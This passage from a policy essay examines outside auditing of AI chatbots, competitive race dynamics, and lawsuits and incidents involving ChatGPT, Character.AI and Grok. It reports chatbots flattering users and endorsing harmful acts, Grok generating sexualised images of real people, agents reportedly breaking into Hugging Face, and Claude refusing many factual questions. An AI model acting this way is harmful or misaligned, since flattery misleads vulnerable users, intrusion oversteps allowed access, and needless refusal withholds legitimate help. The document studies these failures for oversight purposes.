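Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl doubts this because strong evidence of vaccine safety hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. Freedman still has a point about the testers themselves, because a president can pressure a small federal office more easily than several private organisations, although the government would still license those organisations.

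The better argument for private verifiers is that the federal testing centre has little money and few staff. Yet licensing doesn't remove the need for public expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must find that every element of a verifier's plan is adequate, which is hard without people who could have designed the tests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving the Under Secretary a long list of duties while doing little to establish the office. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours competing verifiers, also wants government to have a strong measurement capability of its own.

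Car safety offers one way to combine government oversight with private testing. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, but the government also buys cars from dealers and pays private laboratories, which have the equipment and skill, to crash-test them. A consumer protection agency could similarly open ordinary chatbot accounts and pay private verifiers to test the chatbots. The agency wouldn't see companies' logs this way, but it could check how chatbots respond to users in crisis without asking for permission. This seems a better starting point than a voluntary certificate because it would reach companies that don't volunteer.

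### What certification does to injured users' claims

Fathom's main inducement for developers to opt in is legal protection, which is also the most worrying part of the design for users. If a certified chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide in a way the verifier never tested, and certification shields the company, the parents may lose their claim because of the verifier's poor work. The public may also lose access to information, since lawsuits have been one of the main ways that internal safety documents come out.

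According to the law firm Pillsbury, the first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defence in certain civil cases. An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. American medical device law shows how far such protection can go. After a catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery, he and his wife sued the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that they couldn't sue under state law over the device's design or labelling, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale.

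Some companies probably wouldn't bother with voluntary verification if they faced the same lawsuits either way, which is an argument for the shield. But the shield would most benefit companies with the most dangerous products, and it would give them less reason to look for problems that the verifier missed.

California settled on a milder rule. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A chatbot company could tell the jury that it passed, and the family suing could reply that the test left out long conversations. The Business Software Alliance fears that even this rule will pressure companies into buying audits defensively, and asked legislators to say that the lack of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. From a user's point of view, some such pressure would be welcome.

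The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier instead of the developer. If a catastrophic risk materialises in a model that a licensed verifier assessed, victims can sue the verifier only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and they must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Without some limit on liability, a small verifier might be unable to insure itself against a disaster costing billions. But with near-total immunity, the verifier's main reason to be careful is the threat of losing its licence. Legislators who extended the scheme to companion chatbots would have less reason to copy the immunity, because a verifier could more plausibly insure itself against individual claims.

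## Whether competition weakens safety checks

A company can have sound business reasons to refuse an audit that would do the public a lot of good. The company pays the whole cost of the audit, while most of the benefit goes to users and their families. Competition raises the cost, because rivals can win customers while the audit delays the company's product.

### Why a company may refuse a worthwhile audit

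A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will volunteer for an audit when:

(fall in probability of harm) × (total harm) × (share of harm the company bears) > audit cost + business lost to delay

Suppose, for illustration, that an audit would lower the probability of a serious failure by 0.02, and that the failure would do $2 billion of harm. The company would bear a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and lost users. The audit is then worth $4 million to the company and $40 million to society. If the audit and the delay together cost the company $15 million, it will refuse the audit, even though the benefit to society exceeds that cost.

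Stronger liability can change that decision. If courts made the company pay for half of the harm, the audit would be worth $20 million to the company, and it would volunteer. In this example, the company would break even on the audit if it had to pay for 37.5% of the harm.

A rule that delays all rivals equally would lower the cost of an audit. Suppose an audit costs a company $15 million, of which $3 million is the auditor's fee and staff time and $12 million is business lost to rivals during the delay. If the rivals have to wait just as long, most of those customers stay, and the audit costs about $3 million. If it also brings the company $4 million, the company has little reason to fight the rule.

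Some audits cost more than they are worth to society. If this one lowered the probability by only 0.001, it would be worth $2 million, less than its $3 million cost. The Chamber coalition claims that audits generally don't advance safety, which would mean that the reduction in probability is usually close to zero.

The company's share of the harm also depends on the kind of harm. A family may sue over a death, but someone who slowly drops their friends in favour of a chatbot probably won't, and may be one of its most loyal customers. The company's share of that harm could be close to zero, or even negative if dependence brings in subscriptions. Liability alone is therefore not enough. Amodei, whom thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants to keep existing liability in full and add regulation.

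### What happens as rivals multiply

The best-known model of this problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

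Suppose n teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

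With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Each of the five wins only a fifth of the time, so it seldom bears the consequences of its own carelessness, but cutting corners gives it as large an advantage as before. Halving enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 60%.

Adding rivals doesn't always increase the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With maximum capability (μ) at 5 and enmity between teams (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

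Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can face a higher risk when they know more about each other. In the first example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two teams know each other's capabilities. Publishing how capable each AI model is might therefore speed up a race. Publishing how badly a chatbot treats its users is different, because customers could respond by leaving, and the researchers' model doesn't include customers.

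Chatbot companies also sell alongside each other for years rather than racing until one wins, and each can harm its own users. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a model closer to this, in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team earns nothing if outsiders discover that it ignored safety. As a rough illustration, a careless team that works twice as fast as a careful rival would take two-thirds of the market instead of half. If we ignore other costs, being careless lowers the team's expected earnings once the chance of exposure is above 25%, and independent checks would raise that chance.

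*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. If companies behave similarly, the developers struggling to catch up may need checking most. But experimental evidence is scarce, and this result came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas chatbot users bear most of the harm when a company is careless.

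Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each bear only part of the catastrophic risk they create. If the labs race, they go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. If one lab alone keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common limit would achieve.

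Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't estimates of the real danger. With a starting risk of 25%, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the main case. The comparison between one lab and all of them is more useful than the risk levels.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. That is a large benefit, but the labs would offset some of it by racing harder.

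### What makes outside audits hard to accept

Companies under competitive pressure could also cut back their internal tests, but outside audits have some extra drawbacks for them.

One problem with outside audits is delay. A company can run its own tests overnight and shorten them if a rival announces a launch, while an outside auditor has a contract and a schedule. Even short delays seem to hurt. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons, and the company spent almost a week on further tests before deciding it was safe enough to release. Amodei described the delay as painful because of market pressure, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic was also closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion.

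Another worry is that an auditor who works for several developers could accidentally carry a training method from one to another. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, but thezvi reports that evaluators aren't getting all of it, because even a well-meaning lab has intellectual property to protect.

A company may also fear being the only one with published faults. Suppose an auditor reports that one chatbot mishandles 3% of conversations about suicide. A rival's chatbot might mishandle 8%, but if the rival never hired an auditor, the press will report only the 3%. A rule requiring every company to publish its rate, measured the same way, would solve this because the public could see that the first company's chatbot did better.

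The Chamber coalition worries that plaintiffs' lawyers will read internal risk assessments. The same worry applies to auditors' reports, and it complicates the case for liability. Making companies pay for more of the harm gives them a stronger reason to find problems, but also to avoid having them written down. Legislators can get around this by requiring the audit, so that a company can't protect itself by staying ignorant.

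### Competition for users' attention

Chatbot companies also compete for people's time, and users seem to like some behaviour that a safety auditor would object to. The best evidence concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested 11 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

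Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After eight turns, those who used the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when people read answers about an imagined conflict.

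People nevertheless rated the flattering answers as better, trusted those models more and were more willing to use them again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study reports a 9% difference in rated quality. That's fairly small, but a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot by user ratings would tend to pick the worse adviser. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix the problem.

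Giving the chatbot a neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the influence of flattering advice, and neither did telling people that the advice came from an AI. An outside checker would therefore have to look at what a chatbot tells people about their quarrels. This is practical because it's easy to count how often the chatbot endorses bad behaviour.

The study is limited as evidence about competition because participants had one short conversation and reported what they would like to do. Nobody knows how many would have kept using the flattering chatbot for months, and people may eventually tire of an adviser that always agrees with them.

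In Belli's example, the retired model that OpenAI brought back in 2025 was GPT-4o. OpenAI had replaced it that August with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a Reddit post in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

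OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o that April, so it knew about the danger. Bringing the model back wasn't necessarily a bad decision, since suddenly taking away something people rely on can hurt them too. Users also had other complaints, including limits on how much they could use the new model. But the episode shows how quickly paying customers can get a company to reverse a change. An auditor who thought the warmer model was worse for some of those customers would have been arguing against them.

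### What companies did with their promises

Two leading developers have rewritten their safety commitments with competitors in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's requirements now depend partly on what the least careful frontier developer does.

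Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world could end up less safe because the less careful ones would set the pace. This reasoning is much the same as in the race models, and it may well be right. But a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped this one while competition was intense.

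These changes are good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about what they do, since neither shows that anyone skipped a test.

Companies have sometimes held back or cancelled models even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had hoped to avoid starting a race, but one started anyway. In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI also accepted a disadvantage when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

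### Amodei's pacing essays

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind about the speed of development because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

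The essay sets out three steps. First, developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, although antitrust law makes this difficult. Third, governments seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

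In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and outlined a law to restrain it. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and let evaluators in. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

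Anthropic also took some steps by itself. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

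The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model estimates it will set dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the work that makes models more capable doesn't stop.

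The waiting periods look more useful. If the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He expects a 60 to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During a wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates are very uncertain, but they all fall well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

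Outsiders also can't check that the six-week delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and that it will decide when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, in a section warning investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and weaken its position against competitors. The author accepts that some delay probably occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

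Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before it announced the delay, so users wouldn't have noticed any change. A slower training schedule gives a company more time to test how its chatbot responds to people in distress, but the company may not use the time that way.

### Whether trust sells

Competition can also reward safety. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and his main example is hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also released policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic released it, which gives his view some support. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did.

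Investors didn't punish the six-week delay either. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

Most of these examples come from a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. None of them is sales data, and they concern employees and investors, who follow AI closely. Corporate customers may behave similarly. Software companies routinely pay for independent security audits because large buyers ask to see them before signing a contract. In the illustrative example, an audit that brought in $12 million of profit from new customers would be worth buying even without a change in the law.

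Unlike a business, a 15-year-old choosing a companion app has no procurement staff to vet it. Parents might start looking for a safety certificate if they understood it and all the main apps used the same one. Until then, a reputation for safety will probably attract businesses more than the consumers most at risk, and developers can gain that reputation as easily by appearing safe as by being safe.

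### The argument about China

Many people who accept that competition is harmful still oppose slowing down because China might overtake the United States. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of a year or two could erase that lead.

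Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Alberto argues that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead. China's state-run Global Times described the plan in Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI, which wasn't encouraging for negotiators.

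The argument about competition with China has some force against a long American pause, but much less against safety checks on consumer chatbots. An auditor can test how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers while OpenAI trains its next model. The audit might delay a feature, such as a new kind of memory, but that wouldn't give China a military or scientific lead. A rule covering every chatbot sold in a country would also apply to Chinese ones.

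### What data would settle the matter

The most direct evidence would be a record of how long each company tested each release, how many staff worked on the tests and what the company did about bad results. Researchers could then compare launches that closely followed a rival's with launches that didn't. If companies tested for three weeks in quiet periods but only one week when a competitor had just released something, competition would be the likely explanation. The comparison would have to allow for the size of each update, because small updates need less testing.

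Companies could also measure how much flattery helps them keep users. They can already give randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot and see who comes back. A trial lasting several months would show whether users leave when the chatbot disagrees with them more, and whether those who stay are better off. If few left, companies would have much less reason to resist an auditor's criticism.

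A similar trial could test whether evidence of safety attracts customers. An app store could show a safety certificate to half of the parents looking at companion apps and count how many chose a certified one. To find out whether companies pay for enough of the harm, researchers would need to compare what companies spend on settlements and insurance with an estimate of the total damage. That total, which includes harm that never leads to a lawsuit, will be the hardest figure to get.

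Compulsory audits would provide another test. Researchers could use ordinary accounts to compare how audited and unaudited chatbots treat simulated users before and after the rule takes effect. They would need the companies' cooperation or a law that compels disclosure for the testing records and the trials of flattery.

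## What developers' own checks have caught and missed

Developers publish few records of how they test a chatbot and decide to release it, so most evidence about their checks comes from faults that reached users and from what the companies chose to disclose afterwards. OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of one such fault, an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter people.

### The GPT-4o update

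On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It flattered users, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During training, a chatbot writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

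OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, who try out each model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

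OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But OpenAI had no test for it. An auditor could have found this gap before launch by comparing the Model Spec with the list of launch tests. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts but decided to trust the users who liked the model, which it now calls the wrong decision.

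Users noticed the problem quickly. Many shared screenshots of ChatGPT's answers, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to act, based on user feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. An outside body could hardly have acted faster. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could still reach many people in a poor state of mind.

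OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and it planned to let volunteers try some models early. The GPT-5 system card that August included sycophancy scores, so outsiders could see that the company had kept at least one promise. Outsiders can't check whether a tester's doubts would now stop a launch. Anyone could see the flattery in April, but the public knows that testers were overruled only because OpenAI admitted it. The admission is fairly credible because it makes the company look worse.

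### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August.

The plaintiffs allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's May 2024 launch to compete with Google. Their complaint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2025), says this "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for a different plaintiff, repeats the allegation and quotes an employee who said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The Washington Post had published that remark in July 2024, along with OpenAI's reply that it hadn't cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its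 teams. Nobody outside the company has seen enough of its records to say which tests it shortened or skipped, if any.

The parents also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules. Its earlier guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 the company replaced this with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation", while also telling the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports that, according to the amended complaint, OpenAI revised the Model Spec again about two months before Adam's death and removed suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited content. Outsiders can check these changes because the Model Spec is public. It is harder to tell whether they made ChatGPT more dangerous, since cutting off someone who is suicidal can also do harm.

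The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped it. This may be the most serious claim about the company's checks. If it is true, the monitoring worked but OpenAI failed to act on what it detected, and better tests before launch wouldn't necessarily have helped.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the suit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In a statement on the case, OpenAI (2025) objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public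 can't judge which side describes them fairly. A chatbot can give out a hotline number and still continue a harmful conversation, so the hundred referrals don't settle whether OpenAI is responsible.

No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly or whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the case with others to be handled together, which Adam's father had opposed. The group had 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October lawyers expected four more private suits to join.

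Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI that month. They allege, among other things, that the company moved from one release to the next without enough safety testing, even though whistleblowers had warned of dangers. The allegations are unproven, but the suits could force OpenAI to hand over testing records that outside researchers could not obtain.

### Character.AI and Grok

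Character.AI changed its product more drastically than OpenAI did, but took longer. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims, including wrongful death, proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused his death.

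On October 29, 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. In late 2024 it had given teenagers a separate, more cautious model, presumably thinking this would be enough. Its stated reasons for the new restriction included news reports and questions from regulators, but it didn't cite an internal test that changed its mind. The company agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so her case won't go to a trial that could reveal what it knew. Outsiders can check the restriction by opening an account as a 15-year-old, but only the company can estimate how many teenagers get around it by posing as adults.

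Grok's failure was much easier to see. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network, began asking the chatbot to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

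The pressure to fix this came from users, the press and governments. On January 9, 2026, X limited the image tool in public replies to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. No internal warning is known to have prompted these changes. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had been notorious for years, and a tester could have found the fault in an afternoon with a dozen pictures.

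Because Grok posted its images in public, a small campaign group could estimate the damage within weeks. Outsiders cannot make a similar estimate for conversations about suicide or delusions, which are private.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress, along with evidence that an update earlier that month had improved ChatGPT's answers. The figures below come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

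| | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired answers in live use | Fall according to clinicians | Score on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the live-use and automated figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. So the clinicians' smaller numbers don't directly contradict the larger ones.

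The last column also shows that the GPT-5 model OpenAI had already released gave the desired answer in only 27% of hard mental health conversations. Ordinary users would have seen a much lower failure rate, but OpenAI's launch process had let through a weakness that the company could measure once it built the right test. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

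The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the model to follow it and built the automated graders, so a model could score well by learning the policy's preferred phrases. The clinicians are a better check, but OpenAI recruited them, and pairs of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

The estimates of how many people are in distress are also sensitive to small errors, because the signs are so rare. If 150 out of 100,000 users show real signs of suicidal planning, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 1,150 people, of whom only 13% are real cases. OpenAI can try to correct for such errors by reading the flagged conversations, which outsiders can't do. It acknowledges that small differences in measurement could change its estimates substantially.

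The protections for teenagers are a little easier to inspect. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month, though it said the work was already under way. In October OpenAI (2025) described a version of ChatGPT with more protections for users it identifies as under 18, and a long-term plan to predict users' ages. Parents can see whether the controls exist, but not how often the company mistakes a child for an adult. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing what OpenAI tells parents on its parental controls page.

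In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that users in its internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. If so, this safeguard barely lowers user satisfaction, unlike some measures against flattery.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and each published its findings in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. It also found that nearly all the models from both companies, including Claude, were sycophantic to some degree. A few eventually went along with simulated users who seemed delusional.

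OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. This kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

A rival has the skill to run such tests and little reason to overlook flaws. It counts as a third party, but it has a commercial interest in the result. Each company also chose its own tests and ran them on models rather than on the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Other researchers could repeat many of the tests on the public models, though they couldn't relax the safeguards in the same way. Anthropic reported its findings on GPT-4o more than a year after OpenAI released the model, too late to help its early users.

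### Comparing the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the overall grade is an average.

Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, which appears as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

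The "current harms" area is the most relevant to chatbot users. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D− and xAI an F. This edition was the first to count how companies respond to major incidents. The reviewers mentioned Grok's images, the Raine case and Google's connection to Character.AI, whose technology it had licensed. But the grade also covers military work, watermarks and how well a model's safeguards survive further training, so a parent couldn't use it to choose a chatbot.

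The index relies mainly on public information, and its makers can't verify what companies tell them. They also find it hard to distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that discloses little. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral complained that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised, so the grades partly reflect its own views.

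Even so, the index can show large differences. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is probably meaningful, but the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not be. The Future of Life Institute itself advises treating benchmark results as a minimum, because standard tests miss harms such as delusion and emotional dependence.

A newer index covers less but is more closely tied to testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) ranks models by how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. The ranking can show that a model gives out dangerous instructions too easily, but it wouldn't have caught the GPT-4o update, since people who want praise aren't making a harmful request.

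### Faults that never become public

All of these episodes became public because a fault reached users. A developer that finds a fault before release can usually fix it without telling anyone. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public record still makes developers' checks look worse than they are.

Nobody knows what share of serious faults developers' own checks catch, because the number that become public doesn't show how many were caught before release. If ten serious faults in a company's chatbot become public in a year, its staff might have caught another ten, which would be half the total, or 990, which would be 99%.

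A count of known failures can also make a developer's checks look better than they are, because some faults reach users and never come to light. A company with few known failures might have excellent tests, or its customers might not report the faults they find.

Developers could correct much of this by keeping a log of every serious fault, whether they found it before or after release, and publishing a summary. Each entry would give the dates when staff found and fixed the fault, who found it, which tests had missed it and roughly how many users it affected. It would also record whether anyone had objected to the launch. The entry for the GPT-4o update would have included the testers' doubts. Companies would need a common definition of "serious", or they could pad their logs with trivial faults, and an auditor would have to compare a sample of entries with the original records.

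The Chamber coalition's worry about candour applies here because plaintiffs' lawyers would also read the logs. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, who can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation by reporting it promptly. Such a system is good at revealing new kinds of danger, but it can't show how often they occur because people choose what to report. Measuring a developer's success would therefore require a compulsory log.

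A log would also let outsiders estimate how many faults everyone had missed. Suppose a company finds 40 serious faults in a new chatbot, and an outside team working separately finds 20, of which 10 are already in the company's log. The company caught half of what the outsiders found, so it probably caught about half of all the faults. That puts the total at around 80:

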